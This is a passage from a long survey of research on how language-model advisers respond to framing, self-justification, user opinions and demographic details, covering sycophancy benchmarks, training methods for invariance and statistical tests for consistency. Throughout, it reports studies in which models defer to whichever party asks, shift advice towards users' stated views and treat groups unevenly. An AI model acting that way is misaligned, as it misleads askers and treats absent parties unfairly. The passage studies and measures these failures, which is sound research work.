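These changes mostly favoured the narrator. In a larger sample that included edited posts, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% with the standard instructions to 9.2% with no instructions. Across all the changes to the instructions, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 changed the other way. The direction of the effect is more certain than the 55% figure, because the program that sorted the free-form replies into verdicts was less reliable on the finer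 categories, as were the human readers.

The persuasive sentences did not always work as intended. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted shifted verdicts towards blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest effect of any such sentence. But "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which should have helped the narrator, increased verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine worsened her anxiety. When that denial replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

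Some of these edits also removed information. In one post, the program deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" when it added the self-justification. Remorse can be morally relevant, so the models may have been responding to its absence.

Neutral rewording seems to matter less than slanted wording. In *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots*, Doering and Norman gave models several versions of dilemmas about named characters, such as a student who asks a friend to list her as first author of a paper that the friend mostly wrote. Most models, including GPT-4, made the same recommendation every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers agreed 73% of the time. The test was small, and the models advised a character instead of the person writing, so it offers little evidence about askers who want a particular answer.

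### Affirming whichever side is asking

A more direct test is to let both parties to a conflict tell their side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 Reddit posts whose authors were not at fault according to other users. GPT-4o then retold each story from the wrongdoer's perspective. The models had to say only whether the narrator was at fault, and the score was the share of pairs in which they cleared both narrators:

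(1/*n*) × Σᵢ *c*(*x*ᵢ) × *c*(*x*ᵢ′).

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ′ are the two accounts of conflict *i*, and *c* is 1 if the model clears the narrator and 0 otherwise.

Eleven models cleared the narrators on both sides of a conflict in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. When the models could reply freely, they accepted both narrators' framing in 76% of pairs.

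The 48% measures more than deference. A model that cleared every narrator would score 100%, even though it would treat all askers the same. The score also excludes the opposite inconsistency, in which the model blames both narrators. Wang (2026) audited the pairs in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If a wrongdoer's account omits the offence, a model that clears them may be judging correctly on the facts it has. Using only faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though the rate remained substantial.

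Rewriting the accounts in the third person did not help much either. When Cheng and colleagues tried it, GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. This suggests that much of the problem comes from accepting a one-sided story rather than from pleasing the person who tells it, though a model may still guess which side the user is on.

More recent models also affirm both sides, and how often they do so depends on how people access them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested 1,000 pairs through developer programming interfaces and through ordinary chat websites.

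| Model | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The pairs came from the collection Wang audited, so missing details may have raised all these rates. But missing details can't explain the differences between the columns, because the same pairs went through both routes. Klem and Peters suggest that the extra instructions companies give their chat products may contribute to the differences, but their study could not identify the cause.

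### When framing is evidence

So far, any influence of framing has looked like an error. Decision theorists have a similar principle, description invariance, which says that choices should not depend on how someone describes the same options. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects this as a general norm of rationality, though it quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who considered the principle essential to any theory of how people ought to choose.

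The principle can go wrong when a speaker's choice of words carries relevant information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two logically equivalent descriptions "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. An employee who writes of a colleague that "nine of his ten claims were correct" probably trusts him more than one who writes that "one of his ten claims was false". If the employee has worked with the colleague for years, that trust is some evidence about him. Leong (2017) applies this account to descriptions such as "lean" for ground beef, where responding to the speaker's choice of words can be rational. Sarah Fisher, of University College London, adds that people may not recognise two descriptions as equivalent, and that responding to them differently need not be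 irrational if they don't.

Self-justification can be evidence in the same way. Suppose 30% of people who ask about their own conduct are at fault. Half of them justify themselves in their reports, compared with a quarter of the others. If a report contains a self-justification, the probability that its writer is at fault is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.325 ≈ 46%.

If it doesn't, the probability is 0.15 / 0.675 ≈ 22%. These numbers are invented, but whenever people at fault justify themselves more often than others do, an adviser that ignores self-justification discards information.

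This doesn't mean the adviser should change its verdict. If it blames people only when they are more likely than not to be at fault, 46% is too low. Self-justification doubles the odds of fault in this example, so it can push the probability above 50% only if the rest of the report already put it above one third. An adviser that used this evidence sensibly would therefore change its verdict mainly in borderline cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did find that verdicts blaming nobody or everybody changed 2.7 times as often as those blaming one side. But random variation also affects borderline cases most, so this pattern doesn't show that the models weighed the evidence well.

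Their experiment also can't show that the models were wrong to respond to the added self-justifications. The program added them regardless of who was at fault, so they carried no information about fault. A model that had correctly learned what self-justification indicates in ordinary posts would still have changed some verdicts. Such a model would have learned from observed self-justifications, whereas the program intervened to add them, like the farmer who turns on the sprinkler by hand.

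There are still good reasons to limit the influence of framing. It helps only as a substitute for facts that the adviser lacks. If *K* contains all the relevant facts, then

P(fault | *K*, framing) = P(fault | *K*).

Once the adviser knows what the colleague claimed, what he spent and what his manager approved, the asker's tone is no further evidence of whether the colleague did wrong. If the adviser's judgement still changes with the tone, the adviser is making a mistake.

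Using framing as evidence can also be unfair to individuals. In the example, 54% of those who justify themselves are not at fault. Some may do it because people have often disbelieved them. The evidence can disappear once askers learn how the adviser treats it. If people at fault start defending themselves less often, so that only a quarter of them do, the probability of fault after a self-justification returns to 30%. An adviser that kept using the old figures would then penalise people for a habit that no longer indicates fault.

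### Separating evidence from deference

Evidence can count for or against the asker, while deference moves advice towards what the asker wants. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) defines deference formally. With probability λ, a response repeats the user's stated view whatever the model's own information suggests. Otherwise, it reports that information honestly. Deference in this sense can't explain why self-justification backfired, because it would have helped the narrator.

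Deference could explain some of the cases in which an adviser clears both parties. Suppose an adviser without deference clears the party in the right 90% of the time and the wrongdoer 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, it clears both in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs. Now suppose it defers to the asker with probability λ = 0.2, and both parties claim to be in the right. It clears the first party with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 and the second with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so it clears both in about 26% of pairs. Ordinary errors account for 9 of these 26 points, so the share of pairs in which the adviser clears both parties does not measure the rate of deference.

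Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the two by changing whose opinion the model receives. They asked models for the probability of some outcome or judgement, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion attributed to a named third party, and finally with the same opinion attributed to the user. The third party's opinion may be evidence, so they treat only the additional shift as deference:

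log(*p*ᵤ / (1 − *p*ᵤ)) − log(*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)).

Here *p*ᵤ is the model's probability when the opinion is the user's and *p*ₜ is its probability when the opinion is the third party's.

Across tasks that included moral judgements, the additional shift was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.62 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. For a model that starts at 50%, these shifts would raise the probability to about 52% and 65%. GPT-4o mini's total shift was 0.40, but 0.32 of this also appeared when the opinion was a third party's. Comparing only against a prompt with no opinion would therefore have greatly overstated the model's deference.

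The third party is an imperfect control for advice. The employee saw the receipts, while an unnamed acquaintance may know nothing about them, so an adviser has some reason to give the employee's opinion more weight. The comparison could wrongly count that extra weight as deference. It could also count some deference as a response to evidence because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, quoting only one outside opinion may suggest that the user shares it. A fairer comparison would give the third party the same access to the facts as the asker.

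### The same facts from either side

Invariance can require less than the original ideal and still be useful. Let *k*(*x*) be the relevant facts stated in report *x*. The requirement is

judgement on *x* = judgement on *x′* whenever *k*(*x*) = *k*(*x′*),

even if the reports come from opposite parties to a conflict. "Judgement" here means the assessment of each person's conduct. The recommended next steps may differ, because the colleague can correct his claims and the employee can't. This requirement also avoids the problem with Ben and Carla, since Carla's short report and her full one state different facts.

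Suppose the colleague asks for advice too. He writes that he added 400 euros because the firm never paid him back for work calls on his own phone. The employee's report doesn't mention the calls, perhaps because she doesn't know about them, so the requirement does not yet apply. The adviser could ask her whether the firm owes him money, and ask him whether he ever requested payment and what his manager approved. If their answers establish the same facts, the adviser should give both the same judgement, for example that the firm owed him the money but he should not have recovered it through false claims.

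In an ordinary conversation, the adviser hears from only one party, so it can't compare the two accounts, but it can ask what the other person would say happened. Cheng and colleagues also suggest follow-up questions, though they warn that constant requests for clarification would make conversations worse, and they leave open when a model should ask. A reasonable rule is to ask only when a plausible answer would change the advice. For example, the adviser should find out whether the manager approved the payment before it judges the colleague, but if the employee only wants to know how the anonymous channel works, it doesn't need to ask.

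Questions also make it harder for an asker to benefit from leaving out facts. If the adviser asks Carla whether the colleague has done this before, she has to mention the earlier claims, avoid the question or lie. If she lies, the adviser may have no way to find out, but it can still state its assumption: "If this is the first time, speak to him before you report it." Carla would then know the advice does not apply to her case.

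## Labelling requests and training a model on the labels

Developers who can't settle in general which features are irrelevant can still decide for each request. Demir and colleagues did this for their 2,582 matched pairs, each comparing a black person with a white person or a woman with a man. They labelled each pair separately, so race can be irrelevant to one request and relevant to another.

### Three labels

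| Label | What the two answers should be like | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The same in advice, depth, tone and assumed ability, though names and pronouns may differ | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Different, because race or sex changes what a correct answer contains | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either the same or different | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

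A language model took requests from public collections and wrote the two versions of each. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked that both versions made sense and chose the label, following the policy that domain experts had helped to write. The policy treats positively framed requests as invariant by default. A pair is dependent only if the labeller can cite the specific content that should differ, for instance because the answer must name different people or because race or sex changes a health or risk assessment. Pairs that can't be settled under the policy are labelled agnostic.

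Suppose the employee in the expense-claims case mentions her sex but not the risk of retaliation. By default, the pair made by changing "woman" to "man" is labelled invariant. But a labeller could cite women's higher risk at this firm and label it dependent. The policy doesn't specify whether an adviser may infer an individual's risk from her sex, so the labeller has to decide.

Demir and colleagues describe their labels as contestable moral claims. They plan to release the pairs but not the dataset splits or the rubrics for judging answers, because they don't want to make "ground truth claims" about which requests call for invariance. Their reason is candid, but withholding this material makes the labels harder to criticise. Outsiders can label the pairs themselves, but they can't find out where they disagree with the original labels. Any model trained on those labels will reflect them,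 whether or not anyone can inspect them. A developer could instead publish its labels as its own policy, without claiming that they are correct.

### When groups should be treated differently

Tests that contain only invariant cases reward a model for never distinguishing between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 took equal treatment as the ideal. Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for equal treatment. One question asks which group a synagogue hiring an executive director could restrict its search to, and the correct answer is Reform Jews, not Presbyterians. Another asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

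The benchmark gives each model two scores. Let *N* be the number of questions that call for a distinction, *A* the number of these that the model answers correctly, and *F* the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks out a group. Then

difference awareness = *A* / *N*

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *F*).

Difference awareness is 0 for a model that never distinguishes between groups, and 1 for a model that always does and picks the right group whenever there is one. The second model's contextual awareness on a full set is only 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5, because it also picks out a group in the 1,000 cases where it should treat the groups equally.

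Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had almost perfect scores on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new one. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say neither sex was. Telling models to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. A general instruction can change how often a model distinguishes between groups, but these results suggest it can't teach the model when to do so.

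The benchmark also separates two kinds of question that the label "dependent" combines. Four of its sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as the law, and four are normative, with answers that depend on a stated value. Whether women at the firm suffer more retaliation is a descriptive question, so evidence could show that a label based on it is wrong. Whether advice should adapt to a woman's learned deference is a normative question that a survey of the firm would not settle. Wang and colleagues intend the benchmark for evaluation, not training, and let users choose the sets whose values they accept.

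### Advice to people who say they are autistic

A study of advice to autistic users is a good test for any labelling rule, because the users disagreed about whether advice should change. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) began with 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or dangerous. For each, they wrote a dilemma with two options. In the introversion dilemma, the user feels drained after work and asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home. Six language models then each wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, giving 120 per stereotype.

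The same six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered each dilemma ten times under each of four conditions, producing about 345,000 responses. The user said that they had the stereotypical trait, that they had the opposite trait, that they were autistic, or none of these. Comparing the first two conditions tested whether the dilemmas involved the traits. The advice differed significantly between those two conditions in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

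Saying "I am autistic" changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, mostly towards caution. Models more often told autistic users to skip social events, avoid confrontations, stick with familiar choices and stay home instead of going on a date. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining an invitation in 74.4% of responses when the user mentioned autism and in 15.5% when they didn't. Across the six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. The effect on confrontations was smaller, but it might matter to an autistic employee who asks whether to speak to the colleague about the receipts.

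Stereotypical traits did not fully explain how the models' advice changed for autistic users. If they had, autism should have changed the advice most in the same dilemmas where a trait did. But the correlation between the two effects averaged only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. Testing only for known stereotypes could therefore miss part of the change.

Wohn and colleagues then showed examples to 11 autistic adults in the United States. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the advice made sense. One appreciated caution that could prevent burnout, but another objected, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants welcomed cautious advice in one situation and found it patronising in another. The sample is too small to estimate how common each view is, but it does show that autistic users don't all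 want the same thing.

How the researchers presented the advice also affected these opinions. Many participants suspected condescension when they saw only charts of how often models chose each option, but became more favourable after reading a model's explanation. People who label pairs from the verdicts alone may therefore choose different labels from people who read whole answers. It isn't obvious which group would be right, since a considerate explanation can accompany bad advice.

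None of the three labels works well for the invitation to drinks. Labelling the pair invariant would require the adviser to ignore the user's autism. Wohn and colleagues consider that strange or even dismissive, since people mention their autism because they expect it to matter. Labelling the pair dependent would permit a difference without specifying which one. Labellers must cite the content that should differ, but "go home and rest" is specific enough to meet that rule. Labelling the pair agnostic would accept both the model that outputs "decline" 15% of the time and the one that outputs it 74%.

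A majority vote among autistic labellers would not solve this problem, because the right answer depends on the person and even a label that most of them support would lead to bad advice for some users. A developer could instead label the style and the verdict of an answer separately. Several participants liked the more direct and specific style of the answers to autistic users, so the style could vary while the verdict stayed the same unless the user gave a reason to change it. "Crowded bars exhaust me" is such a reason whether or not the user is autistic. Several participants preferred describing traits like this to stating a diagnosis.

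### Why ordinary training widened the differences

Demir and colleagues started their training experiment with the version of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, that was trained only on conversations that mention no person. They then trained it on the invariant pairs with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each request, the model writes 16 answers, and a second program, called a reward model, scores them. Training makes answers that score above the average for that request more likely and the others less likely.

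After 1,000 training steps, the answers were worse than the starting model's on all four rubric criteria. These are whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer avoids uninvited comments about race or sex.

Part of the cause was the reward model, which had learned from people's preferences between answers. Demir and colleagues tested it by scoring answers that didn't mention race or sex twice, once as a reply to each version of the request. The reward model scored the same answer higher as a reply to the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and to the male version in 73.8%. The table shows the average advantage, grouped by the version the answer was written for.

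| | Written for the white or male version | Written for the black or female version |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage when scored under the white version | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Advantage when scored under the male version | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The general preference for white and male versions, about 0.24 for both race and sex, does no harm in GRPO because it raises the scores of all 16 answers to a request equally, and GRPO compares only those 16 with each other. The harm comes from a bonus for answers that fit the group named in the request. This bonus is half the difference between the columns, or about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for sex. Among 16 answers to a woman, those that seem most suited to a woman get an advantage, so the model learns to answer women and men differently.

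### Comparing both groups' answers under one request

Training on each version separately never compares the answers for the two groups. Training the model to close the gap between the average scores of answers to women and to men would add that comparison. However, it could make identical answers differ if the reward model scores the same answer differently for each group. Suppose the reward model adds 0.24 to everything it scores under the male version. Identical answers might then average 5.00 for women and 5.24 for men, and training would try to close a gap that exists only in the scoring.

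Demir and colleagues avoid this by scoring both groups' answers under the same request. They take the answers written for men, change "he" to "she" and so on, and score them as replies to the woman. In the example, both averages are now 5.00. But if the answers written for women omit the advice to keep copies of the receipts, they might average 4.60 under her request while the men's answers average 5.00. This gap comes from the answers, so training should close it. The full method makes the comparison under both versions and trains the model to reduce

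½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y′*))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x′*, *y′*)] − E[*r*(*x′*, τ(*y*))])²

while still rewarding high scores. Here *x* and *x′* are the two versions of the request, *y* and *y′* are the answers to them, *r* is the score, E is an average over answers, and τ is the program that swaps the words.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal advice, because the method reduces the content of each answer to a single number. If the reward model gives "report it" and "keep quiet" the same score, a model could tell every man to report it and every woman to keep quiet without any penalty. The formula for free text requires much more than equal average scores.

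The word swap uses a fixed list of words, so it misses names and indirect cues. It also changes words about everyone in the answer. In the expense-claims case, it would change "keep copies of his receipts" to "keep copies of her receipts", which changes the colleague's sex as well as the asker's.

The researchers also tried two other remedies: penalising any difference between the model's word-by-word predictions for the two requests, and giving each answer the average of its scores under both. Averaging can favour an uneven answer, since one with scores of 10 and 2 beats one with 5 and 5. Models trained on averaged scores added whole paragraphs of uninvited comments on race or sex, perhaps because such comments scored well under both requests.

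### What the training achieved

Comparing answers under one request worked best. It gave the highest scores on the rubric and about the same general helpfulness as ordinary training. The remaining failures were mostly disclaimers and uninvited comments, not different advice.

Three language models produced the rubric scores, each scoring one answer at a time by estimating how it would have differed for the other group. Because they never compared the two answers in a pair, they could miss a difference between answers that each looked fair alone. A separate comparison of the answers' reward scores under the same request also found smaller gaps than after ordinary training, but those scores came from the reward model used in training.

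The starting model treated people evenly, and although all of the methods slowed the growth of bias, differences in yes-or-no decisions about people still increased. Training meant to make a model more helpful may therefore need repeated checks for invariance, even when it includes a penalty for unequal treatment.

Multiple-choice tests missed many of the failures. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, the model looked less biased after ordinary training, although its written answers had become worse on every criterion. The penalty on word-by-word differences also did well on forced-choice tests but poorly on written answers. When one model trained with that penalty described the jobs of a male and a female "change management executive", it made promoting gender inclusion a central part of the woman's job and told the man that gender doesn't matter.

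Demir and colleagues also trained on a mix of invariant pairs, dependent pairs and requests that mention no person, applying the new methods only to the invariant pairs. Ordinary training lowered the quality of answers to dependent requests, but the new methods did not, which is some evidence that a model can learn to use demographic information selectively. However, the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did under ordinary training. On questions from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues that call for a distinction, the model trained by comparing answers under one request was less accurate than the ordinarily trained one. The selective training therefore did not fully teach the model when to ignore demographic information and when to use it.

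The experiment covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and success with these may not carry over to other features. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three small models to reduce gender bias and tested them on nine attributes. Aggregate results improved, but reducing gender bias noticeably worsened bias on other attributes, an effect called "bias spillover". A developer who trains an adviser to ignore sex should therefore check whether it has become more sensitive to age or religion.

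### Training on a clean version of the request

Another approach needs no labels for pairs, but it needs a version of each request without the irrelevant detail. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) add a cue to a question, such as the user's preferred answer, and train the model to respond as it did without the cue. This made several Google models less likely to adopt users' wrong answers. In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) use a related method for models that score classroom transcripts. They train each model to prefer the reasoning it gives when the irrelevant social details are absent.

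The specification has two parts, a list of cues to ignore and the assumption that the model already answers well without them. A developer can often remove the asker's sex from a request by deleting "as a woman", but can't remove the order of the considerations, because the asker must mention them in some order. Demir and colleagues compare two versions of a request, so neither version has to be free of the cue.

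Irpan and colleagues point out that their method can make a model consistently unsafe if its original answers are unsafe, so they removed such answers from the training data on harmful requests. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models deliberately given bad habits. The training generally suppressed some of these habits but made sycophancy worse, so it could make an adviser that already flatters people do so more reliably.

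Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore too much. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. Two of the methods worked well on hints at the beginning of the question, where the training had placed them, but removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence of hints at the end.

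For one of the four methods, Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that took into account whether the hint was correct. This mostly weakened the protection against wrong hints instead of training the model to ignore only the wrong ones. If the same happens with advice, an adviser trained to disregard the employee's opinion of the colleague could do so even when she has good grounds for it.

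### Adjusting sensitivity to moral context

Developers may also want to change how much a relevant feature counts, but neither labels nor clean versions specify how much it should count. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could break one of Bernard Gert's moral rules. They changed the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule.

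They then adjusted this sensitivity in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the original and altered dilemmas to find a direction in the model's internal numbers, then added α times that direction and rescaled the result to its original length. Yan and colleagues also found a direction, but they removed whatever lay along it to erase demographic attributes. A positive α made the model more sensitive to the kind of context altered in the dilemmas, and a negative α made it less sensitive. With α at −5, the average effect of a change could even reverse. Steering also lowered scores on general tests by 1 to 3 points.

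This method needs a number for each kind of context instead of a label for each request. A survey of 132 people could suggest a target, but it would differ from the models' current behaviour. People's judgements shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, while most models responded more to stated benefits. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model should be and whether it should copy people at all. A single setting for relationships would also apply equally to the firm's auditor and an ordinary employee.

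## Testing whether advice ignores what it should

Suppose a developer swaps two sentences in a report on the expense claims, and the adviser's verdict changes from "report it" to "don't". The new order may have caused the change, but the adviser might also have changed its verdict if given the original report twice. The developer also can't tell from one pair of reports how often order changes the advice.

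### A test in six steps

1. Write many matched pairs for the chosen feature.
2. Have people confirm that nothing else changed, without showing them the adviser's answers. Repair or discard the pairs that fail.
3. Submit identical reports twice and count how often the verdict changes. This gives the noise floor.
4. Submit the matched pairs and calculate the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. The flip rate minus the noise floor is the excess.
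5. Before seeing any results, choose a margin, which is the largest excess that would be too small to matter. Then check whether the data rule out anything larger.
6. Submit other pairs in which a relevant fact changes, such as the strength of the evidence, and check that the advice changes in the right direction. Without this step, an adviser that gives everyone the same answer would pass.

### Checking that only one feature changed

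Language models can write matched pairs quickly, but they make mistakes. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, started from 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." They had a language model change "I" to "you", "she", "they" and so on. After finding errors, they checked and corrected 3,850 sentences by hand.

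Changing a pronoun can make the facts unclear even when the sentence stays grammatical. One sentence was about someone who deserves payment from a patient for keeping him healthy. With "he" as the subject, the sentence included "he keeps him healthy", and a reader could no longer tell who was looking after whom. The researchers gave the patient the same name in every version.

Studies differ in how many people check the pairs and how many pairs they check. Five annotators validated the 227 pairs of short phrases in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026). In their study of 1,000 cases, Kilov and colleagues had two experts judge whether added details were irrelevant, and stopped after 30 cases because the experts almost always agreed. Even if checkers find no faults in 30 pairs, up to about 10% of the other pairs could be faulty, at 95% confidence. A good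 adviser should change its advice when a faulty pair changes a relevant fact, so if 5% of the pairs are faulty in this way, even a perfect adviser could have a flip rate of 5%.

People who run these tests also have to judge which details are morally irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues added short emotional stories to moral questions. They left out stories about events, such as a death in the family, that could excuse someone from their usual duties.

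### Separating the edit from chance

Many researchers try to avoid noise by setting sampling randomness to its minimum and running each version once. Tennant and colleagues did this, but they acknowledge that commercial models are not fully deterministic even at that setting, and that they didn't do more runs because of the cost. Some of the flips they attribute to order may therefore be noise.

Repeating only the original report can also hide an effect of the edit. Let *p* be the probability that the adviser says "report it" on the original report, and *q* the probability on the edited one. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), while one run on each version disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 1, both probabilities are 0.5, so the excess is zero even though the edit has raised the probability of "report it" from 0.5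 to 1.

The tester can avoid this by repeating both versions and using the average of the two disagreement rates as the noise floor. The excess is then

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)²,

which is zero only if the edit leaves the probability unchanged. In the coin-toss example it is 0.25.

Noise is less of a problem for average differences between groups. Random variation flips verdicts in both directions, so it raises the flip rate but doesn't make an adviser say "report it" more often to women than to men. A test of whether advice depends on sex should measure both the flip rate and the average difference, because the flip rate doesn't show which group the changes favour, and the averages can be equal even when individuals' advice changes.

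### When is a difference small enough?

Suppose a developer submits 250 reports twice in the original version and another 250 twice in the edited version. The verdict changes between submissions for 40 of the 500 reports, so the noise floor is 8%. The developer then submits each of 500 other reports once in each version. The verdict changes for 60 of them, a flip rate of 12%, so the excess over the noise floor is 4 percentage points.

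The two samples are independent, so the standard error of the excess is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 500 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. This interval excludes zero, so the developer has evidence that the edit affects the advice. But if the margin is 5 points, the interval includes values on both sides of it, so the developer can't say whether the effect is small enough to ignore.

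More data could settle the question. If the two rates stayed at 8% and 12%, the upper end of the interval would fall below 5 points with about 6,900 reports in each sample. An adviser with no excess would need far fewer reports to pass. If both rates were 8%, 500 reports in each sample would give an interval from −3.4 to 3.4 points, which is inside the margin.

With only 50 reports in each sample, rates of 8% and 12% would give an interval from −7.7 to 15.7 points. The developer would find no significant difference, even though the true excess could be three times the margin. Failing to detect an effect therefore does not show that it is small. Statisticians test for that with an equivalence test, which usually requires a 90% interval to lie entirely inside the margin. In the example with 500 reports, the 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points, so the adviser would still not pass.

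Very different advisers can also have the same excess. An excess of 4 points could mean that the edit completely reverses the advice on 4% of reports, or that it raises the probability of "report it" from 0 to 40% on a quarter of them. To find out which, the tester has to run both versions of each report many times.

Developers have to choose the margin themselves, because no statistical method can determine it. They might accept a margin of 5 points for the order of sentences but only 1 point for the colleague's ethnicity. Setting the margin at people's own level of inconsistency may not be enough, because an adviser that only matched people could still give many askers advice that depends on which fact they mentioned first. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgements also shift with order and wording, and that it is unsettled whether models'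 judgements shift more.

A developer who tests many features should expect some false alarms. If an adviser ignores 20 features and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Researchers therefore often demand stronger evidence from each test. Kilov and colleagues, for example, lowered their significance level from 0.05 to 0.0012.

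### Small talk, order and the user's opinion

Tennant and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran their simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each dilemma had one consideration for an action and one against it. The simulated user gave these in either order, in one message or two. In some conversations the user also made small talk about the weather or stated an opinion about what to do. Another language model rated the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample of the answers, its ratings exactly matched human ratings 86% of the time.

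The small talk made almost no difference on average. All four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.20 points on the scale, set in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rating moved by 0.027 points, with a 90% interval from 0.014 to 0.040. This shift was statistically significant but far inside the margin.

When the user stated an opinion, the average rating moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points in the Gemini and GPT models, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift. The researchers treat the shift in the other three models as a failure, which they call "moral deliberative sycophancy". But even 0.13 points is within the 0.20-point margin they used for small talk, so by that standard the effect of the user's opinion would probably count as negligible too. Either the margin was too wide or the average is the wrong measure. The shift on individual dilemmas reached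 1.5 points, which is some evidence that the average is the wrong measure. The average for small talk could also hide large shifts in opposite directions.

Reversing the order of the considerations changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendation in 22% of cases, the most of any model. On average, the models gave more weight to whichever consideration came last, but this effect was significant only when the two considerations came in separate messages. Someone who mentions the colleague's sick child last might therefore get different advice from someone who mentions the child first. Giving the considerations in one message instead of two also changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases.

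These rates would probably be lower for ordinary requests. The dilemmas came from a collection of cases on which reasonable people could disagree, so a small push could often change a model's recommendation.

The study also included conversations in which the user added a relevant constraint, such as a deadline, that counted against the model's earlier advice. In everyday dilemmas, the average rating moved in the right direction by up to 0.66 points, and by up to 0.40 for Claude. In dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's rating rose by only 0.15 points when the new fact favoured acting.

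The smaller shifts may not have been mistakes, because nobody had specified how much each new fact should change the advice. In one conversation, a hotel guest who had discovered abuses by the management said that armed guards would search everyone's devices, and asked whether to drop the idea of exposing them. Claude recommended leaving safely and reporting the abuses from home. This answer accounts for the new danger while keeping the original recommendation, and it seems better than a complete reversal. A sensitivity test should therefore specify which part of the advice has to change, in this case when and how to report.

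### Why two studies of distractors disagree

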